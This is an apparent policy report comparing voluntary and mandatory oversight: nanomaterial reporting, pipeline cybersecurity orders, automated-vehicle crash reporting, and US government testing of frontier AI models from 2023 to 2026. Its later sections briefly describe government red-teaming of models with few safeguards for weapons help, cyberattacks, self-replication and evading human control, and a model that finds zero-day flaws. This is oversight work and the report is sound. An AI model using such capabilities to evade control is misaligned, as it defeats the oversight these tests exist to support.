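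The agency estimated that companies had not reported about 90 per cent of the different nanomaterials likely to be on sale. It had no complete list to compare with, so it combined a commercial database of materials with an inventory of consumer products. These sources included some foreign suppliers and some products outside the chemicals law, which would overstate the gap, but left out products whose makers did not advertise any nanomaterial, which would understate it. The reported share was higher when counted by chemical instead of by individual material. The submissions covered 28 of the 91 listed chemicals that seemed to be in commercial use at the nanoscale, though for 13 of those 28 companies had reported only research versions.

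Companies had little reason to take part. The work cost money, competitors could free ride on it, and participants gained no protection from later regulation. Taking part could even expose a company to regulation, because the submissions helped the EPA identify several companies that should have been filing compulsory notices for new chemicals.

### Eight years to a narrower rule

In January 2009 the EPA called the programme successful so far but said it would consider how best to use its legal powers to require reporting and testing. Campaigners expected it to act soon. In *Nano reporting goes mandatory*, Denison (2009), a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, noted that California had just ordered makers and importers of carbon nanotubes to submit data within a year and that Canada and France were planning compulsory reporting. Denison concluded that the "voluntary phase" of policy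 might be over.

The voluntary programme was due to end in January 2010, but the EPA did not propose a reporting rule until April 2015. It issued the final version on 12 January 2017, eight days before a new president took office. The new administration kept the rule but postponed its start from May to August.

The Toxic Substances Control Act had let the agency demand such reports since 1976, so a lack of legal authority does not explain the delay. The Environmental Defense Fund (2017) blames opposition "at every step" from industry and other parts of the federal government. The group had campaigned for the rule, but *EPA Issues Final Rule Requiring Reporting on Nanoscale Substances* (2017), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, also mentions scrutiny by the White House budget office and an "outpouring" of public comment.

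The final rule, described in EPA's *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017), requires a company to report each covered material once. The company must supply information it has or can reasonably obtain, but it need not run tests, so nothing replaced the in-depth tier. The rule covers solids only if particles of 1 to 100 nanometres make up at least 1 per cent of the weight and the company makes them that size to gain a special property. It exempts some small companies, small quantities made only for research, and information companies already sent to the voluntary programme. Food, drugs, cosmetics and pesticides fall under other laws. The agency also promised not to publish an inventory of nanomaterials.

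A new version of a reported material often needs no new report. A company generally has to report again only if it changed its process to alter the material's size or properties, and both the average particle size and one other listed property shifted by more than seven standard deviations. In the agency's example, a powder has a surface area of 50 square metres per gram with a standard deviation of 5, so the surface area would have to reach 85 to meet that part of the test. The high threshold prevents ordinary variation between batches from triggering reports, but it also lets a company change a material considerably without reporting it.

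The rule has produced very few reports. In 2017 the agency expected companies to spend about 360,000 hours on it in the first year and 40,100 in each later year. When it applied to renew the rule's paperwork approval in 2024, it estimated 959 hours a year. According to EPA's *Chemical-Specific Rules under the Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(a)*, only 37 companies had reported since 2017, and they had sent 27 reports in the three years to August 2023. The voluntary programme had attracted 29 companies and associations in under a year.

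The comparison slightly understates the rule's results, because the rule exempted materials that the agency already knew about. By 2024 companies had also submitted more than 275 nanomaterials through the separate compulsory review of new chemicals. But if roughly 90 per cent of materials were missing in 2008, 37 companies are very unlikely to account for them all. Either the definitions exclude most of the market or many companies are not complying, and the number of reports alone does not show which.

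### Whether low participation leads to a mandate

Low participation was not enough to produce a mandate in Britain, where one would have been expected first. The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution told the government to make reporting compulsory, but ministers replied in June 2009 that they were leaning towards a revised voluntary scheme and would reconsider compulsion if industry ignored that too. Britain never set up a compulsory register of its own. But from January 2020, the European Union's general chemicals law, which Britain still applied at the time, required companies registering a chemical to describe its nanoscale forms.

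France created a compulsory register through a law passed in 2010. Since 2013, anyone who makes, imports or distributes at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial in a year has had to declare its identity, quantity and uses annually. More than 900 companies and other bodies did so in the first year. Many were distributors, so the same material could appear several times, but the response was still far larger than any the British or American governments had obtained.

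Denison suggests that France and the others had learned from the failure of the voluntary schemes. That may be partly true, but a French national conference on the environment had called for compulsory declarations in 2007, before the American programme opened. The French government had therefore committed itself to a register for its own reasons.

In the United States, the poor response did help to produce a mandate, since the EPA cited gaps in the voluntary data when it first considered one. Nothing made the matter urgent, however. Thalidomide had forced British ministers to act on medicines, and asbestos in children's make-up had embarrassed the FDA, but nobody could identify a person injured by a nanomaterial. The companies and officials who opposed the rule could therefore delay it for years with little political damage to themselves, and argue over every definition in it.

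## Pipelines and automated vehicles: orders under existing powers

The EPA took eight years to replace its voluntary request for nanomaterials data with a rule, although it already had the power to demand reports. Two other American agencies used existing powers to issue mandatory orders in mid-2021. In May the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) issued its first binding cybersecurity orders to pipeline companies, 19 days after an attack had shut down the country's largest fuel pipeline. In June the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Pipeline companies now have to protect their computer systems and have them tested. Developers of automated vehicles have to report crashes, but no federal rule requires them to submit a vehicle for safety review before it goes on the road.

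### TSA's guidelines and reviews

In 2001, Congress made TSA responsible for the security of all transport, including pipelines. A 2007 statute required the agency to send pipeline companies security recommendations, and to issue and enforce regulations if it considered them appropriate. TSA issued no regulations. It published voluntary guidelines in 2011, revised them in 2018 and visited companies to check how closely they followed the guidelines.

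From 2003, one to three officials would visit a company's headquarters and spend seven or eight hours comparing its security plans with TSA's recommendations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Cybersecurity* (2021). From 2008, officials also inspected individual sites, such as pumping stations, that the company had identified as critical.

Jack Fox, who ran the pipeline programme until 2016, thought this worked better than regulation. If TSA wanted companies to do something differently, he said, "we could have that change the next day with one phone call". The companies also preferred it, because electricity firms had faced compulsory cybersecurity standards since 2008 and pipeline operators did not want the same. At a congressional hearing in 2010, an industry witness said that regulations "waste a lot of resources". Both remarks appear in *Colonial hack exposed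 governments light touch oversight of pipeline cybersecurity* (2021), a Washington Post investigation that Stars and Stripes also published.

TSA officials said that no operator had ever declined either kind of review. Few voluntary programmes have such a record, but a company only had to give a day of interviews and could ignore any recommendations that followed. Firms could therefore agree to a visit even though TSA's unused power to regulate put hardly any pressure on them.

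### What GAO found in 2018

The near-perfect participation hid large gaps, which GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) describes. TSA concentrated on the 100 most important pipeline systems, which carried about 85 per cent of the energy moved by pipeline. The operators of at least 34 of those systems told TSA they had no critical facilities, so it had no sites to inspect there. Officials replied that these companies had enough spare capacity to cope with the loss of any one site. But the criteria were vague, and three of the ten operators GAO interviewed said some companies might be taking advantage of this.

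TSA also lacked staff. Its pipeline branch had 14 people in 2013 and only one, Fox, in 2014, after a reorganization moved specialists into general teams. The agency did no headquarters reviews in 2014. By 2018 the branch had six people, and with help from contractors it completed 23 headquarters reviews in ten months. That was enough to meet its target of reviewing each major company every two or three years, since 46 reviews would cover all 100 systems.

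Few of the reviewers knew much about computer security. Six of the ten operators doubted that TSA's staff and contractors had the expertise to assess it fully. Fox tried to hire a couple of specialists in 2008 but never got them. A consultant quoted by Stars and Stripes said assessors accepted general answers without following up.

TSA also did not know whether its advice had any effect, because for more than five years it had kept no record of whether companies acted on recommendations from the headquarters reviews. It chose which companies to visit using a risk ranking it had last calculated in 2014. GAO made ten recommendations for improving the voluntary programme, and the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, accepted them. GAO did not recommend making the programme compulsory.

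In the month GAO reported, TSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, began a more demanding voluntary review. Specialists examined how a company had designed its networks and wrote a detailed report on the weaknesses they found. It was TSA's first pipeline assessment devoted entirely to cybersecurity.

### The Colonial Pipeline attack

On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline discovered ransomware on its business computers. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The company feared that the infection could spread to the equipment controlling the flow of fuel, so it shut down its whole network, about 5,500 miles of pipe. Colonial paid the attackers $4.4 million on the day of the attack. The pipeline was shut for nearly a week, and petrol ran short along much of the East Coast.

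Colonial had never refused a government review, but it had put off TSA's new in-depth one. E&E News' *Colonial touts cyber ‘best practices.’ It was still hacked* reports that the company took part in TSA's annual interviews, which covered some cybersecurity controls. When TSA first asked for the in-depth review in 2020, Colonial was moving offices and working under Covid restrictions. The two sides spoke again in March 2021 and tentatively discussed a date in mid-May, which turned out to be about a week after the attack. Nobody knows whether the review would have prevented the attack, which happened even though Colonial had hired four outside firms to assess its security over the previous four years.

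There had been warnings before the Colonial attack. Chinese state hackers targeted 23 American pipeline operators between 2011 and 2013, and an attack in 2020 closed a natural gas facility for two days, but neither affected drivers' petrol supplies. After Colonial, the voluntary system was very hard to defend in public, and the Department of Homeland Security abandoned it before investigators had established how the attackers got in.

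### Two directives in two months

TSA issued its first directive on 26 May. It applied to operators that TSA had notified of their critical status. They had to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours, appoint a coordinator whom officials could reach at any time, and compare their practices with TSA's guidelines and report any gaps within 30 days. According to TSA, every covered company submitted its assessment. The guidelines were still voluntary, but companies now had to tell the government where they fell short of them.

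The second directive, issued on 19 July, went much further. It required companies to adopt specified protections against ransomware and other attacks, write a plan for keeping fuel moving if their systems failed, and have a third party review the design of their networks every year. This annual review was a compulsory equivalent of the in-depth review that Colonial had postponed, although the government no longer had to conduct it.

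DHS's *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021) sets out the legal power behind both orders. The head of TSA may issue a security directive without notice or public comment after deciding it is needed immediately to protect transport. The directive expires after 90 days unless a board of senior officials ratifies it. The board includes the secretaries of homeland security, transportation, defence and the Treasury, or their delegates. It ratified the first directive in July and the second, unanimously, in August. The directives then ran for a year from the date they took effect.

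Congress had created the power to deal with sudden threats, and TSA could have used it for pipelines at almost any time in the previous two decades. The attack left the law unchanged but made the power politically easier to use.

### The rewrite and the renewals

Operators objected strongly to the July directive. TSA had drafted it without public comment and kept the detailed measures confidential. The industry's main complaint, according to ITPro's *TSA amends cyber security requirements for pipeline operators*, was that the rules ignored differences in how pipelines work and use technology. A measure that is routine on office computers can be risky on equipment that has to run continuously. Companies could ask TSA to approve an alternative, but only for one measure at a time.

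In July 2022 TSA revised the directive to set outcomes and let companies choose how to achieve them. TSA (2022) said it had developed the revision with extensive input from industry. An operator had to keep its office and control networks apart, for example, restrict access and watch for intrusions, and it described its approach in a plan. The Record attributes the change to the operators' backlash. TSA did not return to the voluntary system, however, and the next year's renewal also required companies to test and evaluate their plans (TSA (2023)).

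TSA renewed the directive again in July 2024. The next version took effect on 3 May 2025, according to *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), a guide to the rules by the cybersecurity company Dragos. A new president had taken office in January promising to cut regulation, so the renewal suggests that the measures had become uncontroversial, or at least that nobody wanted to drop them and be blamed for the next attack.

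The orders also spread to railways. GAO counted five directives for pipelines and rail by late 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) reports more than twenty since the original two, presumably because it counts each renewal as a new directive.

Compliance takes far more work than the old reviews did. PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes regulations, reports that TSA expected about 100 operators to spend a total of 80,231 hours a year, or about 800 hours each, on the paperwork for its pipeline reviews and assessment plans. The headquarters interview in the old reviews took at most eight hours, although companies must also have spent time preparing for it.

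### The permanent rule that TSA has not finished

Emergency directives are an odd basis for permanent regulation because they expire, and the duties end unless TSA renews them. In November 2024 the agency proposed a rule that would remove the need for renewal. It would cover about 293 operators, including 115 pipeline systems, 73 freight railways and 34 public transport and passenger rail operators. The other 71 are bus companies, which would mainly have to report incidents.

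Higher-risk pipeline and railway operators would need a TSA-approved cybersecurity programme. They would evaluate their whole business every year against a recognized federal framework, keep a plan listing who was responsible for each protection, and have independent assessors test whether the protections worked. TSA put the cost at $2.14 billion over ten years, which averages about $7 million per operator, though the bus companies would presumably pay much less. According to Livesay (2024), in *TSA official*, the proposal also took account of industry worries about how the government handles sensitive information.

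Public comment closed in February 2025, but TSA had still not issued a final rule in June 2026, 19 months after proposing it. The emergency orders that the rule would replace took 19 days to appear. The Congressional Research Service suggests that President Trump's orders to reduce regulation could delay or narrow the rule. Companies have also complained about overlapping requirements. Two other agencies in the same department have their own rules on reporting cyber incidents, with different deadlines and definitions, and a pipeline operator with a port terminal might have to follow all three sets.

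### Safety self-assessments for automated vehicles

No American official approves a car before it goes on sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA writes the standards, investigates defects and can order recalls. None of the standards covers how well software drives. A company can therefore put an automated driving system on the road in an otherwise ordinary car without federal approval, although some states, including California, require a permit.

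In September 2016 NHTSA asked companies to send it a letter covering 15 safety topics, ideally four months before they began testing a new system on public roads. The topics included where the system could operate, what it did when something failed and how the company had tested it. The agency said it might later make the letters compulsory. It also discussed approving vehicles before sale, which would have required a new statute.

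The Trump administration replaced this policy a year later with a lighter one. The new policy cut the list to 12 topics, dropping privacy and ethics among others, and replaced the letter with a "voluntary safety self-assessment" that it encouraged companies to publish. NHTSA told companies that they did not need to submit anything to the agency or wait for a response before testing. It listed the published documents on its website but did not evaluate them, so the voluntary review requested in 2016 had become something closer to a published pledge.

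By November 2019, 16 developers had published a self-assessment. More than 60 companies held permits to test automated vehicles in California alone, so at most about a quarter of developers had taken part. Uber had not published one when one of its test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a group funded partly by insurers, compared the published documents to marketing brochures. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot regulate, found that they varied widely in detail. It recommended that NHTSA require a self-assessment from every company testing on public roads and evaluate each one.

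### The House bill of 2017

Early in the voluntary programme, Congress nearly made the self-assessments compulsory. The House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote in September 2017. The bill would have required developers to submit safety assessments to NHTSA, but would have barred the agency from delaying testing or sales while it reviewed them.

In return, the bill would have raised the number of vehicles NHTSA can exempt from federal safety standards, in stages, from 2,500 to 100,000 a year for each company. These exemptions matter to anyone who wants to build a car without a steering wheel. The bill would also have stopped states from setting their own rules on how automated vehicles are designed or perform.

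A similar bill passed a Senate committee in October 2017 and then stalled. Several Democratic senators, including Dianne Feinstein, Richard Blumenthal and Edward Markey, thought it would put unproven vehicles on the road with too few safeguards. The death in Tempe strengthened their case. Trial lawyers and consumer groups wanted a guarantee that companies could not force injured passengers into private arbitration. In December 2018 supporters tried and failed to attach a revised version to other legislation, and the bills lapsed when that Congress ended.

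Compulsory self-assessment was one of the less disputed parts of the bill, but it failed because its sponsors had tied it to exemptions and to limits on state law that critics would not accept. The FRESH Act on food ingredients later had a similar problem.

### The Standing General Order

On 29 June 2021 NHTSA issued a Standing General Order requiring 108 named companies to report certain crashes involving two kinds of technology. Automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, do all the driving in at least some conditions. The more common driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steer and control speed while a human supervises. A company had to report a crash if the system had been in use at any point in the 30 seconds before it.

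Companies had to report a serious crash within a day of learning of it and update the report after ten days. Serious crashes included those that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, required a tow truck or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Developers of automated driving systems also had to report minor crashes every month. A company that failed to report could be fined nearly $23,000 a day, up to about $115 million.

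NHTSA issued its order under its power to demand information when it investigates possible defects. There had been several fatal crashes involving driver assistance, though no single disaster like Colonial, and a new administration had taken office in January. Before the order, the agency often learned of such crashes from the press or from complaints.

The first results, published in June 2022, covered about ten months. Companies reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, including 273 in Teslas, and another 130 involving automated driving systems. NHTSA warned against using these figures to rank companies. Teslas send crash data to the manufacturer automatically, whereas other manufacturers might never learn of a crash, and the order did not require companies to report how many miles each system had driven.

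In April 2025 the agency announced an amendment that narrowed the order. From June, companies had five days to report a serious crash and no longer had to send the ten-day update. They no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle needed towing, and they had to report a minor crash involving an automated driving system only if it caused more than $1,000 of damage. The transport secretary, Sean Duffy, presented the changes as a way to remove unnecessary paperwork. The changes also reduced what outsiders could learn about driver assistance, which far more people use than automated driving.

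### The penalty for Cruise

The order had its clearest test in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA on time, but neither its first report nor its ten-day update mentioned the dragging.

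In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and accept closer supervision. Two months later, in a criminal case, it admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. These were small sums for General Motors. Cruise had suffered more damage when California's motor vehicle department suspended its permits within weeks of the crash, partly because the department believed the company had withheld information. The state could do this because it required a permit. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

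The case therefore gives some support to compulsory reporting, because the requirement made omitting a material fact a punishable offence. An equally serious omission from a self-assessment would have been much harder to punish. But NHTSA learned how the robotaxi would behave with a person underneath it only after this had happened.

### AV STEP and the bills that followed

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme that would have been a large step towards federal safety review. Independent assessors would have examined how a participating company managed safety and its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe. The company would have sent NHTSA regular data, and the agency could have attached conditions to its participation.

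In exchange, participants would get a simpler route to exemptions from safety standards designed for human drivers. But in April 2025 the next administration began offering this benefit outside AV STEP, by opening an existing exemption programme, previously limited to imported vehicles, to those built in the United States. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, received an exemption under that programme in August. NHTSA appears not to have finalized AV STEP, which companies have much less reason to want if they can get an exemption elsewhere.

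A new SELF DRIVE Act, which a House subcommittee approved in February 2026, revives the bargain proposed in 2017. It would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case and would raise the exemption limit from 2,500 vehicles a year to 90,000. It would also restrict state rules, which was one of the main obstacles to the 2017 bill. Congress had not enacted a safety case requirement by late 2026.

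### Why one order went further

The legal powers of the two agencies account for much of the difference. TSA can issue orders to a pipeline company immediately if it thinks security requires them. NHTSA can demand information quickly, but to set requirements for vehicles before they are built, it generally has to write a safety standard. The standard must be objective and practicable, which usually means a test that any laboratory can repeat. Engineers know how to write such a test for brakes, but there is no agreed test for whether software drives safely in ordinary traffic.

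TSA also had measures ready to impose, because its guidelines, federal cybersecurity standards and the in-depth review all existed before the attack. Its directives made much of this advice mandatory for companies. NHTSA's self-assessments listed topics but set no standard for a good answer, so they contained little to enforce.

The law does not fully explain why NHTSA required crash reports rather than safety self-assessments. A self-assessment is also information, and NHTSA could probably have demanded one from the same 108 companies, at least as part of an investigation. In 2019 the accident investigators had urged it to require them. Manufacturers would find crash reports harder to oppose, since few companies want to argue publicly that a regulator should not be told about deaths. Automated vehicles had also caused no shock comparable to a fuel shortage across several states. Their crashes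 happened one at a time, and the industry could answer each by pointing to the tens of thousands of people who die every year in cars driven by humans.

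## Frontier AI testing in the United States, 2023 to May 2026

In 2021 TSA and NHTSA used existing powers to demand information from companies. President Biden did the same for artificial intelligence in October 2023, when he ordered the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later, ending the requirement. The department's voluntary tests of unreleased models, which began in August 2024, continued under Trump. By May 2026 five developers had agreed to the tests, up from two.

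### What a government test involves

A test begins when a developer gives CAISI access to a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. CAISI often tests versions with few or no safeguards, because developers train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, and testers learn little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards.

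Much of the work is red-teaming, in which testers act like attackers to find flaws and dangerous abilities. In cybersecurity, they test whether the model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In biology and chemistry, they assess how much it would help a person without specialist training to make a weapon. Testers can also examine the product's own security. In July 2025 CAISI worked with OpenAI to find and fix security flaws in systems such as ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for its users.

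The developer receives feedback on how to make the model safer. According to NIST, experts from other agencies can take part in the tests and comment through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes. The public has no right to see the results, though CAISI has published some. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

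CAISI cannot block a model's release. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes the original memoranda as not legally binding, and NIST's announcements mention no promise by developers to wait for a favourable result. British drug companies in the 1960s did promise not to sell a new drug without the Dunlop committee's approval. CAISI also has no call-in power like that of CFIUS, so it cannot later force a developer that withholds a model to submit it.

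### The commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, before any government testing had begun, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight public commitments at the White House. They agreed to have people inside and outside their companies test major new models for biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks, for the ability to copy themselves, and for harms to society such as discrimination. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, because anyone who steals them can run the model. Other commitments covered rewards for people who report flaws, ways to identify AI-generated images and sound, and public reports on what each model can and cannot do.

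The outside testers could be independent experts, so the companies had not agreed to let officials test anything. They promised only to "work toward" sharing information on risks with governments and each other.

The voluntary commitments were meant to be temporary, like the British drug review of 1964. The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) calls them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies intended to keep them until regulations covering much the same issues came into force.

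The original wording also left a large gap. The commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4, so they would not have covered a new model that only matched GPT-4. Eight more companies joined in September, and the version they signed, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

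### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. He based its compulsory part on the Defense Production Act, which also gives the president the power to block foreign takeovers. The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. A model with safeguards against such uses still counted.

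The order also set a provisional threshold based on computing power, probably because a developer cannot be sure what a model will be able to do before training it. The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) puts the threshold at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second also had to report its location and computing power. At its theoretical maximum speed, such a cluster would reach the main threshold in about eleven and a half days. Real clusters are slower, but officials would still have learned from the reports where the largest training runs could take place.

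Companies had to report their training activities, their protections for model weights and their red-team results. Until NIST issued testing guidance, the reports had to include any existing results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. Companies did not have to hand over the model or wait for permission to release it. NHTSA's crash order had similar limits, but the AI reports could reach the government before anything had gone wrong.

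The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules, under a separate emergency powers statute, requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their computers.

### The agreements of August 2024

The memoranda that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024 gave officials access to the models themselves, so the voluntary programme let them examine the technology more closely than the compulsory one did. The two programmes were connected, since NIST said the tests built on both Biden's order and the 2023 commitments. The American institute planned to give the companies feedback, working closely with its British counterpart.

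Both companies had an obvious reason to appear co-operative, since voluntary testing might make laws regulating AI seem less necessary. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) noted that California's legislators might vote that week on a bill to regulate AI broadly. The agreements were not a last-minute response to the vote, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced about a month earlier that the company was working with the institute on early access to its next model, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Promises to Provide US Government Early Access* (2024).

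### How the companies scored on their commitments

By the end of 2024, most of the 16 companies that had made voluntary commitments to the White House had published evidence of meeting only some of them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched for each company's own public documents dated up to 31 December 2024. A company scored one point for each indicator the documents showed it had met, and zero otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest.

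The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had joined less than six months before the cut-off, scored 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for advanced AI developers, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent.

Protection of model weights was the weakest area, and 11 companies scored nothing on it. The average score is 17 per cent in the paper's summary but 22.9 per cent in its results, and the individual company scores fit the lower figure. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws were the second-weakest area, at 34 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, both through their testing agreements. The researchers found no public evidence that the other 14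 companies had shared non-public information on risks with officials.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments called mainly for public reports, so a company could fulfil the others privately and still score zero on them. The security result is especially hard to interpret, because describing defences in detail may help a thief. Some scores were also generous, because companies whose models generated no images or sound automatically passed the indicators on labelling them. This raised the average on those indicators to 92 per cent, from 84 per cent among the eight companies whose models did generate images or sound.

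The vague wording of the commitments also made scoring harder. Meta, for instance, earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. The White House had not set up a way to monitor the commitments, and the study could not show whether they had changed companies' behaviour.

### The reversal of January 2025

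President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda he cancelled in a single document, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). In its opening section, he attacks diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy but does not mention AI. CIO Dive reports that Trump considered the requirement to submit safety tests too burdensome and bad for innovation. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act.

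Three days later Trump signed a second order, on AI. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that might obstruct American dominance in AI. The testing agreements were obvious candidates for review because NIST had publicly connected them with Biden's order.

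The agreements remained in place after the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 and kept it within NIST. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* criticises "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security", but it also directs CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for national security risks. CAISI was to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Its other tasks included evaluating foreign AI systems and opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

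As Wang and colleagues point out, the order did not end the 2023 commitments either. They were the companies' own promises, so Trump could not revoke them. In February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) reaffirmed a different set of promises, made at international summits in Britain and South Korea. But nobody was monitoring the White House commitments, so a company could have stopped observing them with few people noticing.

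### Why the testing survived

The memoranda were agreements between NIST and the companies, so they did not end automatically with Biden's order. But they were not binding, so the Commerce Department could have withdrawn, and Trump's second order gave it a reason to. Officials must therefore have had some reason to continue the agreements.

The companies' own interest probably explains much of this. OpenAI and Anthropic stayed, and three more developers joined, even after California's governor vetoed the state bill in September 2024 and Trump ended federal reporting four months later. The threat of a mandate had clearly weakened, though states went on writing AI laws, which suggests that the companies were not taking part mainly to avoid one. OpenAI was getting skilled outside help with its security, and Lutnick, in his statement, offered the whole industry a single point of contact in government.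 MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from an advocacy group, attributes the unit's survival to support from industry groups, the public and lawmakers of both parties.

The tests' link to national security made them easier for the new administration to defend. The 2023 commitments had included bias and discrimination, subjects that Trump's officials disliked, whereas Lutnick's list named only cyber, biological and chemical risks. But Trump revoked Biden's reporting order even though it covered similar dangers under a national defence statute. The security argument therefore seems to have protected the testing only because companies took part voluntarily.

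Low cost may have helped the programme survive, but the evidence is indirect. Neither Lutnick's statement nor NIST's announcements mention a budget. CAISI completed a little over two evaluations a month between the first agreements and May 2026, which suggests a fairly small operation. Keeping the programme was also politically easy, because no company was asking to be released from it.

Continuity among the unit's leaders explains little. Elizabeth Kelly was director when the first agreements were signed in 2024, and Chris Fall held the post by May 2026. Fall replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who was reportedly pushed out after four days (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The technical staff may have been more stable, and their parent agency, NIST, stayed the same throughout.

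### The agreements of May 2026

By the spring of 2026 the administration had a more urgent reason to test models. Anthropic had developed Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company withheld it from the public. Axios's *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes panic in Washington over Mythos and reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched its abilities. CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, a day after reports that the White House was considering an executive order on new models.

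The new agreements allow testing in classified environments, whereas Lutnick's statement a year earlier had given CAISI the lead only on unclassified evaluations. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnership with Anthropic was continuing, although two months earlier the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" and effectively blacklisted it.

In the same announcement, NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations. It did not say how many took place before release or how they were divided among developers. Because it also did not say how many new models had gone untested, the figure shows that the programme was active but cannot be used to calculate a participation rate.

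The announcement soon disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Rozen (2026) reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* that on 11 May the link led to an error message and later to CAISI's general site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why. The text survived in an e-mail bulletin from NIST, and nothing indicated that the agreements had ended. Three weeks later Trump signed an executive order on the voluntary review of new models. The unit has since been renamed again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists voluntary agreements with developers among the unit's tasks and gives the same three examples of risk that Lutnick gave in 2025.

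## Frontier AI review since the executive order of June 2026

CAISI had already tested frontier models for almost two years under voluntary agreements with developers. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to set up a second voluntary review, led by the NSA. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had already released. By December six companies had also promised to hire outside safety auditors. Officials spoke of several of these measures as though they were mandatory, but only the export controls clearly had legal force against a company.

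| Date in 2026 | What the government did | Legal force against a developer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Ordered agencies to design a review and invited developers to use it | None |
| 12 June | Ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding export controls, lifted on 30 June |
| Late June | Asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to selected partners first | None, though officials had other powers in reserve |
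| 29 September | Obtained promises from six companies on internal controls and audits | None announced |
| 9 October | Told all AI companies to report incidents immediately | No statute or penalty named |
| 16 October | Published ten practices for handling incidents | None |
| 3 December | Agreed dates with the six companies for keeping their promises | None |

### The order abandoned in May

Anthropic's Mythos model prompted the new review. Tom's Hardware reported that in April a preview version found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organizations, through Project Glasswing. Officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible executive order, and an early draft would reportedly have made review compulsory. In early May Axios reported that the leading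 developers were co-operating, partly "to avoid more draconian steps".

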